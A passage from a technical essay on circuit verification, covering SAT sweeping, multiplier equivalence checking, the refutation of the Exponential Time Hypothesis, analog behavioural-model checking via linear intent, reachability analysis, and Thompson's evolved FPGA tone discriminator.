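The designs are equivalent, but a tool that cuts at *y*<sub>1</sub> and *y*<sub>2</sub> and treats them as independent will also try *y*<sub>1</sub> = 1 with *y*<sub>2</sub> = 0. The designs then output 1 and 0, so the tool reports a mismatch. This is a false negative, because no values of *a* and *b* make *a* AND *b* true while *a* OR *b* is false.

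Berman and Trevillyan first proposed simplifying a miter through its equal internal signals in 1989. Reda and Salem write in *Combinational Equivalence Checking using Boolean Satisfiability and Binary Decision Diagrams* that this method already suffered from false negatives. Later tools replace the cut variables with the earlier logic when a mismatch appears, or try several different cuts. Reda and Salem's tool works out relations between the cut points in advance. In the example, it would find that *y*<sub>1</sub> = 1 implies *y*<sub>2</sub> = 1 and add the clause (NOT *y*<sub>1</sub> OR *y*<sub>2</sub>), so the solver can't choose the impossible combination.

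Pairing registers can also produce false mismatches, because it turns every register into a cut point. If a controller has three registers and exactly one of them holds a 1 at any time, only three of the eight combinations ever occur, so a mismatch in one of the other five doesn't show that the designs behave differently.

A cut can cause a false alarm, and an engineer may spend a day investigating a mismatch that isn't real. But it can't cause a false proof, because if the two halves agree even on impossible values, they also agree on the possible ones.

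### SAT sweeping

Somebody still has to find the equal signals, and a miter with a million gates has about 500 billion pairs to consider. The standard method, SAT sweeping, goes as follows:

1. Simulate the miter on random inputs, and group the signals that had the same value every time. These are candidates for being equal.
2. Take the candidate pair nearest the inputs, and have a SAT solver search for an input on which the two signals differ.
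3. If the solver proves that there is no such input, merge the two signals into one.
4. If it finds one, simulate the miter on that input. This separates the pair, and often other candidates too.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the next pair, moving towards the outputs.

Random simulation is poor at proving anything but very good at discarding pairs that differ. On one industrial miter, a million rounds took less than a tenth of a second and left only 113 candidate pairs (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization*).

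The order of the proofs matters because each merge makes later proofs easier. If two signals each depend on thousands of gates, but the tool has already merged everything except the last five gates on each side, the solver may need to consider little more than those ten gates. Sweeping therefore gives most of the benefit of a cut, but it keeps the logic behind the merged signals, so the solver can still rule out combinations that never occur and avoid the false negatives a cut can cause.

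Many of the solver's calls find a counterexample showing that two signals differ and can't be merged, which is a slow way to tell them apart. Mishchenko and colleagues reduced these calls by flipping one bit at a time in each counterexample and simulating the results. The number of such calls fell by about half in cases where they had taken up most of the running time. They say they don't know why this works, but suspect that signals which are hard to tell apart differ mainly on inputs close to the counterexample. The tool also doesn't have to prove every internal pair of signals equal, because from time to time it tries to solve the miter's final output directly, with a time limit that grows at each attempt.

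Biere and colleagues took 341 circuits from a 2012 hardware verification contest and 324 from 2020, and compared each with an optimised version of itself. ABC, an open-source tool that uses sweeping, solved 335 of the 2012 problems and 320 of the 2020 ones within 5,000 seconds. Kissat solved 330 and 298 even with its own sweeping and its substitute for hashing turned off. So most of the problems were not very hard, and sweeping helped mainly with the last few percent. Commercial synthesis can also change a circuit more than the single ABC command that produced these optimised versions. Still, Biere and colleagues fairly describe equivalence checking as one of the oldest and most successful formal methods in industry.

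Kissat can also write out its proof for a separate program to check. It produced 309 proofs of equivalence for the optimised versions of the 2020 circuits, and the checker confirmed all of them. An engineer therefore has to trust only the checker, which is far simpler than the solver.

### Multipliers

Sweeping fails when the two circuits have few internal signals in common, and multipliers are the classic case. A multiplier first forms partial products, as in long multiplication on paper. For two 64-bit numbers, a simple design has 4,096 of them, one for each pair of bits. The multiplier then adds these in columns until two rows remain, and a final adder combines them.

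There are many ways to do each step. The additions can run one after another or in a tree, and Booth encoding handles several bits at a time and forms different partial products. These choices affect the intermediate results. To add three numbers, one circuit might compute (*p* + *q*) + *r* and another *p* + (*q* + *r*). The totals are equal, but *p* + *q* and *q* + *r* are different numbers, so there is nothing to merge until the end. Reda and Salem give the example of a Wallace multiplier, which adds in a tree, against a Booth multiplier. Two circuits written independently for the same job can have different intermediate results throughout, and so may two neural networks trained separately.

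Multipliers also contain long chains of XOR gates, which are hard for SAT solvers to handle. If one input of an AND gate is 0, the output must be 0, so a single guess can determine the output. The output of an XOR gate always depends on both inputs, so a solver can guess all but one of the inputs to a chain of XORs without determining the result.

This becomes a problem at surprisingly small sizes. In 2001, Reda and Salem tried to compare a 16-bit multiplier from a standard set of benchmarks with an optimised version, without using any equal internal signals. Neither a SAT solver alone nor binary decision diagrams alone, an older method that stores a whole function as a graph, got past the tenth of the 32 outputs. Combining the two methods proved all 32 in 43 minutes. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that modern SAT solvers still could not prove in 12 hours that the middle outputs of two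 16-bit multipliers were equal.

An exact form of simulation did it in four minutes. It computes each signal's value for all 2<sup>*N*</sup> combinations of the *N* inputs, packed into long words. For 32 inputs each signal would take up half a gigabyte, so the tool works through the combinations in blocks. The running time doesn't depend on whether the gates are ANDs or XORs. On the industrial miter mentioned above, the SAT solver couldn't prove 10 of the candidate pairs in an hour each, while exact simulation proved them in 3 to 132 seconds. The reverse was true for 16 other pairs, which the SAT solver proved in less than a hundredth of a second. Some of those had more gates and twice as many inputs as the pairs it couldn't prove, so size didn't explain its failures.

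The HybridCEC tool estimates the density of XOR chains behind each pair and uses that estimate to choose a method. On 50 industrial arithmetic circuits, it proved 23 more than ABC's sweeping command and was over a hundred times faster on 30 percent of them.

Another approach uses algebra, where a multiplier has a very short specification. The tool writes each gate as a polynomial in which every variable is 0 or 1: *a* AND *b* is *ab*, NOT *a* is 1 − *a*, and *a* XOR *b* is *a* + *b* − 2*ab*. A half adder, which adds two bits, has a carry *c* = *ab* and a sum *s* = *a* + *b* − 2*ab*, and it should satisfy 2*c* + *s* = *a* + *b*. Substituting gives

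2*ab* + (*a* + *b* − 2*ab*) = *a* + *b*,

so the circuit is correct for every input, and nobody had to try any. For a multiplier, the tool starts from the statement that the output number minus the product of the input numbers is 0. It then replaces each signal with its gate's polynomial, working back from the outputs. If the multiplier is correct, everything cancels.

This works well when the half adders and full adders are recognisable in the netlist, because the product terms cancel within each adder. Logic synthesis keeps the multiplier correct, but it makes the adders hard to recognise by sharing and rearranging gates across the boundaries between them. Terms that would have cancelled immediately then remain for many steps and multiply with one another, and the polynomials can become too large for the computer's memory.

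### ReVEAL

*ReVEAL* (Chen, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) verifies an optimised multiplier by comparing it with an unoptimised one, which avoids running the algebra on the optimised netlist. The tool has a library of 64 unoptimised multipliers for each width, which an algebraic tool has already proved correct. It predicts which of these designs the optimised netlist came from, then uses ordinary equivalence checking to prove that the two match. If the prediction is right, the two circuits share many internal signals, so sweeping works.

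A neural network makes most of the guess from two small pieces of the circuit, which it takes in as graphs of gates. The logic behind the eight lowest output bits shows how the circuit adds up its partial products, because the final adder has hardly any effect there. The logic just behind the highest bits shows the type of final adder. These pieces look much the same at any width, which is probably why a network trained on multipliers of 32 to 60 bits also worked on 64, 128 and 256 bits. It always identified the method of adding partial products, and it identified the final adder 85 percent of the time. The right adder was among its top three choices in 98 percent of cases, so ReVEAL tries three templates in parallel.

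ReVEAL solved all but one of 256 optimised 64- and 128-bit multipliers within an hour each, while the best purely algebraic tool solved 191. ReVEAL averaged 174 seconds, compared with 936 for the algebraic tool, and used about an eighteenth of the memory. It was also 13 times faster than RefSCAT, an earlier method that rebuilds a reference multiplier from the netlist. That comparison is weaker because RefSCAT isn't publicly available and its times come from its own publication. It also covers only eight circuits, and ReVEAL was slower on one of them.

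A wrong guess by the neural network can't lead ReVEAL to a false proof, because every template in the library is a correct multiplier, and any netlist equivalent to one of them is too. But a wrong guess can slow the proof or keep it from finishing. For one 64-bit circuit, the right template took 3 seconds. Templates with the wrong final adder took from 3 seconds to 85 minutes, and templates with the wrong method of adding partial products mostly timed out. When Chen, Kaufmann and colleagues deliberately miswired some circuits, an equivalence checker found a counterexample in a twentieth of a second on average. ReVEAL can also supply certificates for the template's proof and the equivalence proof, which separate programs can check.

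RevSCA, an older algebraic tool, lacks this separation. It also looks for adders in the netlist, but it then rewrites the circuit based on what it finds. Errors in recognising adders changed the function of the circuit being checked, and RevSCA reported nine of the 256 correct multipliers as buggy.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the satisfiability problem for formulas whose clauses each have three variables, any of which may have a NOT in front. Until October 2026, most researchers believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that there is some constant *c* > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps on the hardest formulas with *n* variables. If they were right, faster algorithms could make *c* smaller but never reduce it to zero.

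The hypothesis is false. OpenAI announced an algorithm on 26 October that takes time

(*n* + *m*)<sup>O(1)</sup> × 2<sup>O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*)</sup>

for a formula with *n* variables and *m* clauses, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow sets out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The factor that multiplies *n* in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so no constant *c* works. An internal Claude model had found a similar algorithm ten days earlier with no human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both companies checked their results in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs.

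The factor shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and leaving out the hidden constant, log log *n* / √log *n* is about 0.97 for a million variables and 0.66 for 2<sup>100</sup>. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), Stefan Szeider calculates from the algorithm's own settings that it tries every combination unless the formula has at least 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), expects that no version of the algorithm will beat CDCL in practice.

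A further obstacle for equivalence checking is that translating a miter into clauses creates a variable for every gate, not just for every input. A standard multiplier for two *N*-bit numbers has 2*N* inputs but on the order of *N*<sup>2</sup> gates. The exponent in the new bound therefore grows almost as fast as *N*<sup>2</sup>, while the exponent for trying every input is only 2*N*. So even for enormous multipliers, the new algorithm has a worse guaranteed running time than exhaustive testing. Fortnow makes the same point about the travelling salesman problem, where the translation into 3-SAT also adds too many variables for the result to help.

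The refutation removes a reason for thinking that hard equivalence problems must take exponential time. But the new bound still grows faster than any polynomial, and whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists is the P versus NP question, which remains open. Engineers rely on the netlist having come from the RTL, and have never relied on the worst case being easy to solve.

### From the Pentium bug to proofs in production

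In 1994, users discovered that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided wrongly. For 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727, it gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. The divider looked up part of each step in a table that was missing five entries. Intel estimated that random pairs of numbers would trigger the error about once in nine billion divisions, so a million random tests would have had roughly a 1 in 9,000 chance of finding it. Replacing the chips cost Intel $475 million.

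An equivalence check could have caught the error only if the reference design had the complete table. Trying to prove the property that defines division would have caught it in any case: the quotient times the divisor, plus the remainder, equals the dividend, and the remainder is small enough. Intel later made such proofs a regular part of checking its arithmetic circuits. In 2009 its engineers reported that, for the part of the Core i7 that executes instructions, they had made formal proof the main method of verification and dropped coverage-driven testing. The work took about twenty person-years.

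Arithmetic circuits are unusually well suited to formal verification because they can be specified exactly in a line or two of mathematics. A memory controller or a power-management unit has no such short specification, so engineers have to write many separate properties and hope that they have not left any out. The effort this takes is probably one reason why engineers did not use property checking on most of the designs in the 2022 survey.

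## Why analog circuits are designed by hand and how they are checked

An equivalence checker can split a digital circuit at a cut point because the logic after the cut doesn't affect the logic before it. Four equal resistors are enough to make an analog circuit that doesn't split this way.

A voltage divider is two resistors in series between an input and ground, and its output is the voltage at the point between them. If the resistors are equal, the output is half the input. An engineer who connects an identical divider to the output of the first and analyses each one separately will predict that a 1-volt input produces 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 volts, but the actual output is 0.20 volts.

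The prediction fails because the second divider draws current from the first. Let *V*<sub>1</sub> and *V*<sub>2</sub> be the voltages at the two midpoints. At each midpoint, the current flowing in must equal the current flowing out. The four resistances are equal, so they cancel, which leaves

1 − *V*<sub>1</sub> = *V*<sub>1</sub> + (*V*<sub>1</sub> − *V*<sub>2</sub>)

*V*<sub>1</sub> − *V*<sub>2</sub> = *V*<sub>2</sub>

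The second equation gives *V*<sub>1</sub> = 2*V*<sub>2</sub>, and putting that into the first gives *V*<sub>2</sub> = 0.20 and *V*<sub>1</sub> = 0.40. The first divider's output has fallen from 0.50 to 0.40 volts, although its resistors are the same.

A buffer between the two dividers restores the output to 0.25 volts. An analog buffer is an amplifier with a gain of one that draws almost no current from its source. Making the second divider's resistors a hundred times larger nearly restores it too, giving 0.249 volts. But a buffer uses power and adds noise and a small error, which later stages don't remove. Larger resistors are noisier and slow the circuit. Analog designers therefore leave many blocks unbuffered and design them together.

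Neither equation can be solved without the other, so a simulator has to solve them together. SPICE, the standard simulator for analog circuits, solves for every voltage in the circuit this way. The current through a transistor is a curved function of its voltages, so SPICE starts from a guess, replaces each curve with a straight line at that point, and solves the resulting linear equations together. It uses the solution as its next guess and repeats until the answer stops changing. When signals vary over time, it repeats the whole process at every small time step. Designers began to adopt SPICE in the early 1970s, according to Labrecque's *Near-Term Industrial Perspective of Analog CAD*. Before that, they mostly solved the equations on paper.

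### Matching, parasitics and process variation

An analog block usually has only a few dozen devices. *Optimized is Not Always Optimal* (Scheible, 2022) explains that the difficulty comes from how many things affect them. Temperature on a chip often varies by more than 100 kelvin, and device properties typically vary by double-digit percentages from manufacturing alone. The package bends the silicon slightly, which changes the transistors, and currents leak between blocks through the silicon underneath them.

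Designers deal with much of this by making results depend on ratios. A current mirror, for example, uses two identical transistors to copy a current. If the factory makes every transistor on the chip 15 percent stronger, a 100-microamp input still produces a 100-microamp copy, because both transistors changed equally. If one is 1 percent stronger than the other, the copy is off by 1 microamp. To make the transistors match, designers give them the same shape, orientation and surroundings. They often split both into pieces and interleave the pieces, so that a gradual change across the chip affects both transistors equally.

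The netlist records how the two transistors connect, but not that they have to match. A tool that puts each transistor wherever it fits best could ruin the mirror without breaking any written rule. Scheible and Lienig write in *Automation of Analog IC Layout* that such requirements often exist only as a note on the schematic or in the designer's experience. They add that analog designers usually create, place and wire devices at the same time, while digital tools do these steps one after another.

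Layout also adds parasitics, the unintended resistances and capacitances of the wiring. Changing the schematic to compensate for them can force a new floorplan. Liu (2025) writes in *Automated Analog Layout Methodologies for Mixed-Signal SoC Implementation* that it can then take days or weeks to get back to a layout that passes the factory's checks.

To check a design against manufacturing variation, engineers simulate it at the corners or use Monte Carlo simulation, which gives the devices slightly different random properties in each run. In 2006, Labrecque reported that companies with their own factories favoured Monte Carlo, while those without usually had to rely on corners because they lacked the statistical data. Monte Carlo estimates how many chips will work. If 300 simulated copies all pass, the true failure rate could still be about 1 percent, since a circuit with that rate would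 pass all 300 runs about one time in twenty.

### Automation since the 1980s

The first synthesis tools stored an expert's method. IDAC, from the 1980s, had a design plan for each topology. The plan was a fixed sequence of calculations that turned a specification into transistor sizes. IDAC ran quickly, but somebody had to write each plan, and the user still had to choose the topology. Writing a plan typically took four times as much effort as designing the circuit once, according to *Synthesis Tools for Mixed-Signal ICs*, a 1996 survey by Carley, Gielen and colleagues. A plan would therefore save effort only for a circuit that engineers designed at least five times. OASYS reduced the work of writing plans by reusing the plans for small blocks within larger blocks.

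From the late 1980s, researchers replaced the plan with a search, in which a program repeatedly adjusted the sizes and calculated the performance. For some of these tools, engineers had to derive the performance equations. Others, such as FRIDGE, ran SPICE for every candidate, which made it easy to add new circuits but took a long time. Searching could work very well. For a radiation detector's front end, a system from Leuven found sizes that used 7 milliwatts, compared with 40 for an expert's design. It saved power partly by using more of the noise allowance. The specification allowed 1,000 electrons of noise, and the program's design had 905 while the expert's had 750.

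Other tools automated layout. KOAN and ANAGRAM II, from Carnegie Mellon, placed and wired the transistors of a single block, merging neighbouring devices where that reduced stray capacitance. Carley and colleagues, some of whom worked at Carnegie Mellon, show two amplifier layouts produced by the tools beside four manual ones and judge that the automatic layouts compare favourably. A person still had to design the amplifier and size its devices.

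Automated design tools did not change ordinary practice much. In 2006, after commercial tools had been on sale for several years, Labrecque of the design-software company Synopsys wrote that most designers still worked by hand, using SPICE simulations. No tool could reliably invent a circuit topology. Using an optimiser also meant writing down all the constraints, which designers had little reason to do if they could meet the specification without one.

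In 2013, BAG, the Berkeley Analog Generator, returned to the approach of storing designers' expertise. A designer writes a program that generates the circuit and layout, and can rerun it with new sizes or for another manufacturing process. Liu notes that its successor, BAG2, still depends heavily on the designer's knowledge and takes a lot of work for each new design. MAGICAL and ALIGN generate the layout automatically from a finished netlist, using a mixture of expert rules, search and machine learning. Liu objects that MAGICAL accounts only for symmetry, which isn't enough for high-performance circuits.

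In Liu's own approach, each transistor, resistor or other analog device sits in a "LEGO cell" whose layout follows the rules for digital standard cells, so modified digital tools can place and wire it beside ordinary gates. Liu used the cells for two interface designs in a 12-nanometre process. The designer still supplies the schematic and specifies which devices and wires must be symmetrical. The cells make the layout modular, but one device can still load another.

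Learning-based tools have since begun to take over sizing and repair as well. In 2022, Scheible described attempts to train neural networks to output an amplifier's transistor sizes from its desired performance, but thought the networks needed to mature before industry could use them. Yoshioka's AI agents can now do much of the expert's cycle of trial and repair, but the analog circuit still has no equivalent of RTL against which a tool could prove the result correct.

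### Physics, markets and designers' preferences

Scheible estimates that the analog parts of a mixed-signal chip often take more than 90 percent of the design effort while providing only a few percent of the functionality. If the analog share of functionality is 3 percent, analog design takes about 290 times as much effort per unit of function as digital design. But Scheible measures functionality by counting devices, which inflates the digital share because digital circuits need so many. The estimate is also for chips such as those in car electronics, which have many sensors and power stages, and wouldn't apply to a large processor. Scheible and Lienig earlier claimed only that the analog effort often matches or far exceeds the digital effort.

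Scheible's explanation for the gap is physical. An optimiser searches a mathematical model of the circuit, and the result is useful only if the model includes everything that matters. Adding temperature, stress and stray coupling makes the model more accurate but also makes each candidate slower to evaluate, so the search covers fewer of them. Scheible summarises this as

*Q* = *E* × *M*,

where *Q* is the quality of the real design, *E* is the efficiency of the search and *M* is the detail of the model. It isn't meant as an exact formula. The point is that raising *M* lowers *E*, which limits *Q*. Digital design largely avoids the trade-off because noise margins and the clock have already simplified the physical circuit, so a simple model is good enough.

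Scheible concluded from this that optimisation alone would never automate analog design as fully as digital design. Yoshioka's agents don't contradict that, since they started from earlier designs and could use knowledge that isn't in an optimiser's objective. But they make it less plausible that only human experts can have such knowledge.

Market size might also explain the gap, since a company will invest less in a tool that fewer people will buy. Even a large total market for analog tools may divide into small ones, because there are many topologies and each needs its own design plan, which took considerable effort to write for IDAC. This division would result from the physics, which prevents a few standard blocks from serving everyone. Labrecque's account counts against the simpler explanation that the total market was too small for companies to build tools, because they did build them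 and most designers didn't use them.

The third possible reason for designing by hand is designers' preferences. EEJournal's *Analog Standard Cells*, a report on a talk by the Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz, notes that small secondary effects matter in analog circuits and that designers sometimes exploit them. It also suggests that some designers may worry about their jobs. Scheible considers distrust of automation a symptom of the technical problem, and says that analog designers try to use every degree of freedom to suppress disturbances.

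Analog designers still have some choice. Digital designers accepted larger chips in return for standard cells, and analog designers could in principle accept higher power use and more noise in return for buffered, reusable blocks. This would be a bigger sacrifice, because customers are often paying for low power and low noise. But the expert who used 40 milliwatts where 7 would do wasn't at the limit of what physics allows, so some circuits probably have performance to spare. Physics seems to be the main reason analog circuits are designed by hand, and it also explains much of the market problem and the distrust. It doesn't determine how much performance designers should give up to make their circuits easier to check.

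### Behavioural models in mixed-signal chips

Engineers have to test a chip's digital and analog parts together, particularly when digital circuits continually adjust the analog ones. Running SPICE alongside a digital simulator is slow, and the digital part may need a long start-up sequence before there is anything useful to test, so engineers replace each analog block with a behavioural model, a short program that computes what the block should do without simulating its transistors.

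*Model Validation of Mixed-Signal Systems* (Lim, 2012) describes how digital designers tend to treat this model as the specification, while analog designers regard it as an approximation of their circuit. Often nobody checks whether the model matches the circuit. The resulting errors are usually trivial, such as a reset signal that is active high in the model but active low in the circuit, or a control signal whose bits are in reverse order. The analog circuit passes its own simulations and the digital part works with the model, but the finished chip fails.

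Formal tools can check the digital side of such a connection. In *Analogous Alignments* (2024), Mohanty and Gadde at the chipmaker Infineon verified a digital interface to an analog memory by writing a model of the memory that a property checker could handle. The model produced the memory's "ready" and "busy" signals, among others. The method found several bugs early, but the proofs concerned registers and communication, so they would not show whether the memory's transistors store a value reliably or whether the model matches those transistors.

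### Linear intent

Horowitz's student Lim developed a way to check the model against the transistors. It relies on the observation that, for a single block, a digital function is harder to cover with tests than an analog one. This complicates the comparison between digital and analog.

Suppose a block has *N* analog inputs and its output is

*y* = *a*<sub>0</sub> + *a*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + … + *a*<sub>*N*</sub>*x*<sub>*N*</sub>.

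There are only *N* + 1 unknown constants, so *N* + 1 well-chosen tests determine the output for every combination of input values. With 20 inputs, 21 tests are enough. A digital function of 20 bits has 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, input combinations, and without further information you can't infer the output for one combination from the output for another. Digital tools avoid trying every combination mainly by using the structure of the circuit, whereas here the shape of the function keeps the number of tests small.

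Lim argues that most analog circuits have a linear intent, although few are exactly linear. Designers want an amplifier's output to be proportional to its input, and they call departures from this distortion or offset. An engineer can describe a slightly curved response by adding a few terms to the linear model. If the response changes greatly over the input range, the engineer can divide the range into pieces and fit each one.

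An oscillator seems to contradict this, because its output switches abruptly between high and low. Suppose an oscillator runs at 1 gigahertz, and raising its control voltage by 50 millivolts speeds it up to 1.1. After 5 nanoseconds, the faster output is half a cycle ahead, so it is high where the original would have been low. After 10 nanoseconds, it is a full cycle ahead and the two voltages are the same again. The difference in voltage is not proportional to anything useful. The phase, which is the number of cycles completed so far, is

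φ(*t*) = φ(0) + ∫ (α + β*V*) d*t*,

where *V* is the control voltage and α and β are constants. Doubling the change in *V* to 100 millivolts doubles the lead after 10 nanoseconds to two cycles. In phase, the oscillator is linear.

The same change of variable works for a phase-locked loop, a circuit that adjusts an oscillator until it is synchronized with a reference clock. For other circuits, the right variable may be delay, or the fraction of time a clock is high. Interpretability researchers hope for a similar change of variable in neural networks, where a feature may correspond to a direction in the activations.

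When a current *I* adjusts a circuit's gain, the output is proportional to *I* × *x*, which isn't linear in the two inputs together. Lim treats the circuit as two linear systems, one from *x* to the output with *I* held constant, and one from *I* to the gain. This is reasonable because *I* usually changes much more slowly than *x*.

Digital controls can bring back the exponential growth. If *M* bits switch the block between different circuits, for instance by turning parts of it off, each of the 2<sup>*M*</sup> configurations needs its own tests. But most digital inputs to analog blocks adjust a quantity in small steps, and the effects of their bits add up, so testing each bit once is enough. Lim's tool recognises such bits by removing each one's part of the circuit and checking whether the remaining structure is unchanged.

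### The equivalence checker and the 40-way converter

An engineer first specifies which variable Lim's checker should use for each input and output, the allowed ranges, and how to measure the result. The tool then runs the same tests on the transistor netlist and the behavioural model, fits a linear function to each set of results, and compares the constants of the two functions.

Lim's example is a circuit that adjusts the fraction of time a clock is high. The netlist has gains of −1.0 from the incoming clock and −0.026 from the control voltage. A correct model has gains of −1.0 and −0.028. In a model with the control inverted, the second gain is +0.028. Real-valued constants never agree exactly, but typical wiring mistakes change a gain's sign or greatly change its size, so the comparison doesn't have to be very precise.

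The minimum of *N* + 1 tests can't reveal that the circuit is nonlinear, because a linear function with *N* + 1 unknown constants can always fit *N* + 1 results. So the checker also runs extra tests that vary the inputs together. If the linear function fits poorly, either the circuit doesn't behave as assumed or the engineer set up the test incorrectly.

Lim tried the checker on blocks from an analog-to-digital converter in which 40 smaller converters take turns sampling the signal. Several designers had written the circuits and their models, and some of the original models were wrong. The model of the block that supplies reference currents had one current flowing in the wrong direction and did not halve that current's response to a control setting in half-current mode. The model of the input sampler left out a shift in the circuit's output, about 27 millivolts in one test, that occurs when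 the sampler switches from tracking the signal to holding it.

Lim also planted errors, one of which inverted the least significant of six bits that control a current. When the checker treated the six bits as a single number, the gains were 0.0132 for the circuit and 0.0131 for the model, so the comparison barely showed the error. When it fitted each bit separately, the lowest bit's gain was 0.027 in the circuit and −0.027 in the model. The result therefore depends on choosing the right variables, and the tool can't always choose them alone. It didn't identify the six bits as one control because they belonged to two differently built groups of three, although this didn't increase the number of tests.

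The method gives good evidence that a model matches a circuit, but unlike a SAT solver's answer, that evidence isn't a proof over all inputs. The method also covers only the inputs that someone included. Lim's tests of the reference-current block left out the supply voltage, which does affect the circuit, because the original model ignored it. According to EEJournal, Horowitz's approach requires a separate input for every physical quantity that matters, including temperature if necessary. Undeclared interactions make analog circuits hard to check part by part, and the smoothness of each block doesn't reveal them.

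Smooth behaviour can also end suddenly. A phase-locked loop usually contains a divider that lowers the frequency of the oscillator's output before the loop compares it with the reference. If manufacturing variation makes the divider too slow, it may miss cycles when the oscillator runs fast. The loop then measures a frequency that is too low and speeds the oscillator up further, so it never locks. A linear model fitted near normal operation would not predict this failure. Lim proposes adding checks that report when the model is used outside the range where the fit is valid.

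Analog functions are harder to verify than digital ones only in some respects. A well-isolated analog block that is meant to be linear may need only a handful of tests, while even a 16-bit multiplier can be too hard for a SAT solver to verify. Digital circuits have the advantage when blocks are combined, because a digital block's behaviour in isolation remains a reliable guide to its behaviour in the chip.

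### Reachability analysis

Some researchers have tried to prove properties of analog circuits directly. A circuit's state consists mainly of the voltages on its capacitors and the currents in its inductors. A reachability tool starts with a range of possible states and calculates a region that contains every state the circuit could reach within a given time. If the region contains no forbidden state, the property holds. The region may also include states the circuit can't reach, so the tool can raise a false alarm, but it can't miss a violation that is possible under the equations it was given.

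The number of state variables limits this method. Ten values for each of four variables give 10,000 combinations, and with 20 variables there are 10<sup>20</sup>. Tools can calculate with whole regions of values instead of listing every combination, but these regions are hard to track accurately when the equations are nonlinear. Tarraf and Hedrich's *Automatic Abstraction of Analog Circuits to Hybrid Automata* puts the limit at about 20 state variables when the equations are linear within each region of operation. It calls formal verification of transistor-level analog circuits "still an open problem".

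Their answer was to simplify the circuit first. Abu-Haeyeh and Hedrich improved the simplification in *Formal Verification of Nonlinear Analog Circuits using State Space-Based Model Order Reduction*. Their program samples the circuit's possible states and finds a linear approximation at each one. It then groups states where the circuit responds similarly and describes each group with a linear equation that has far fewer variables. The result is a hybrid automaton, a set of simple equations with rules for switching between them. This also uses linear intent, since a typical amplifier has one large linear region and a few others where its output has reached a limit.

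For a low-pass filter with 11 transistors, the program reduced 24 variables to two. A reachability tool then proved that, after a large step at the input, the filter's output never falls to −2 volts. It also proved that the output responds within a required time.

The largest example was a buffer with 97 transistors and about 4,000 resistances, capacitances and other passive elements, most of them from the layout. The program reduced the buffer's 882 variables to four, and the reduction itself took 7.5 seconds. But the reduced model's relative error over the tested frequencies was about 30 percent in the buffer's normal region and about 100 percent in its other region. Abu-Haeyeh and Hedrich show reachability results only for the filter. A proof about the four-variable model would establish little about the real buffer unless it allowed for errors of that size.

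Fan, Meng and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying nonlinear analog and mixed-signal circuits with inputs*, kept the nonlinear equations and worked with much smaller circuits. Their tool simulates the circuit from one starting state, and then calculates how far apart a nearby starting state could end up:

‖*x*(*t*) − *x*′(*t*)‖ ≤ ‖*x*(0) − *x*′(0)‖ × *e*<sup>γ*t*</sup>.

If γ is −1, a difference of 0.1 shrinks to at most 0.037 after one unit of time. If γ is +1, it could grow to 0.27. The tool surrounds the simulated path with a tube of this width, which contains the paths from every nearby starting state. If the tube avoids the forbidden region, all of those starting states are safe. If it partly overlaps the region, the tool divides the starting range into smaller pieces and repeats the check on each piece.

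They applied this to inverters, NOR and OR gates and simple storage elements, treated as analog circuits. Even these had more than a hundred logarithmic and exponential terms in their equations. The storage elements were especially hard to verify because, near the metastable point between 0 and 1, tiny differences in the starting voltage grow rapidly. Each proof covers every starting state in the chosen range, but only for one input signal.

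## A circuit designed by evolution, and what the comparison predicts

Digital and analog circuits use the same transistors. A group of transistors works as a logic gate only because engineers follow rules, such as letting every signal settle before the clock ticks. Adrian Thompson's *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996) describes an experiment that dropped these rules. A search program could connect the gates of a digital chip in any way, and Thompson scored the results only on their output. Training a neural network is also a search scored on outputs, so the experiment is a useful case that falls between chips and networks.

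### Thompson's tone discriminator

The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of cells whose functions and connections software can change. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of the chip's 64 × 64 grid. Each cell could compute any logic function of two inputs and exchanged signals only with its four neighbours. A string of 1,800 bits, 18 per cell, described each circuit.

The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one and output a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. With a clock this would be easy, because the circuit could count ticks during each cycle. Thompson supplied no clock and no components outside the chip, and many people thought the task was impossible. A cell on the chip responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the 1 kHz wave lasts a millisecond, more than 200,000 times as long.

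The search program was a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. It started with 50 random strings and loaded each one into the real chip. It then played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and measured the chip's average output voltage for each. A string's score was essentially the difference between the two averages. The best string went into the next generation unchanged. The program made the other 49 from parents it chose at random, favouring high scorers. It spliced two parents together 70 percent of the time and flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each new string. Each circuit took about five seconds to test, so 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

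None of the first 50 circuits could do the task. The best put out a constant 5 volts and scored slightly above zero because of noise. After 220 generations, the best circuit mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 3,500 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, apart from rare spikes that disappeared by about generation 4,100. The search needed a score that rewarded small improvements. Thompson's earlier attempts, which recorded only whether the output was above or below the threshold for a logical 1, failed.

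He writes that some of the intermediate waveforms would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". At generation 220, part of the output rippled just below the normal level for a 1, faster than the chip's gates can switch between 0 and 1. A gate is a high-gain amplifier, and designers can ignore the voltages between 0 and 1 only if the gate has time to settle. The evolved circuit had many unclocked loops, in which a gate's output could affect its own input before the gate had settled. The exact delays and the voltages between 0 and 1 then matter, so a truth table no longer describes what the gate does. The final output was a clean 0 or 1 only because clean outputs scored higher.

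### The 32 cells that mattered

Thompson traced the wires and found that only about half of the 100 cells could affect the output. To find out which cells actually did, he used ablation. A program picked a cell at random, held its output at 0 or 1, and measured the score again. If the score fell, the program restored the cell. Otherwise it left the output held and picked another cell. In the end, 32 cells remained whose outputs he couldn't hold constant without harming the circuit's behaviour.

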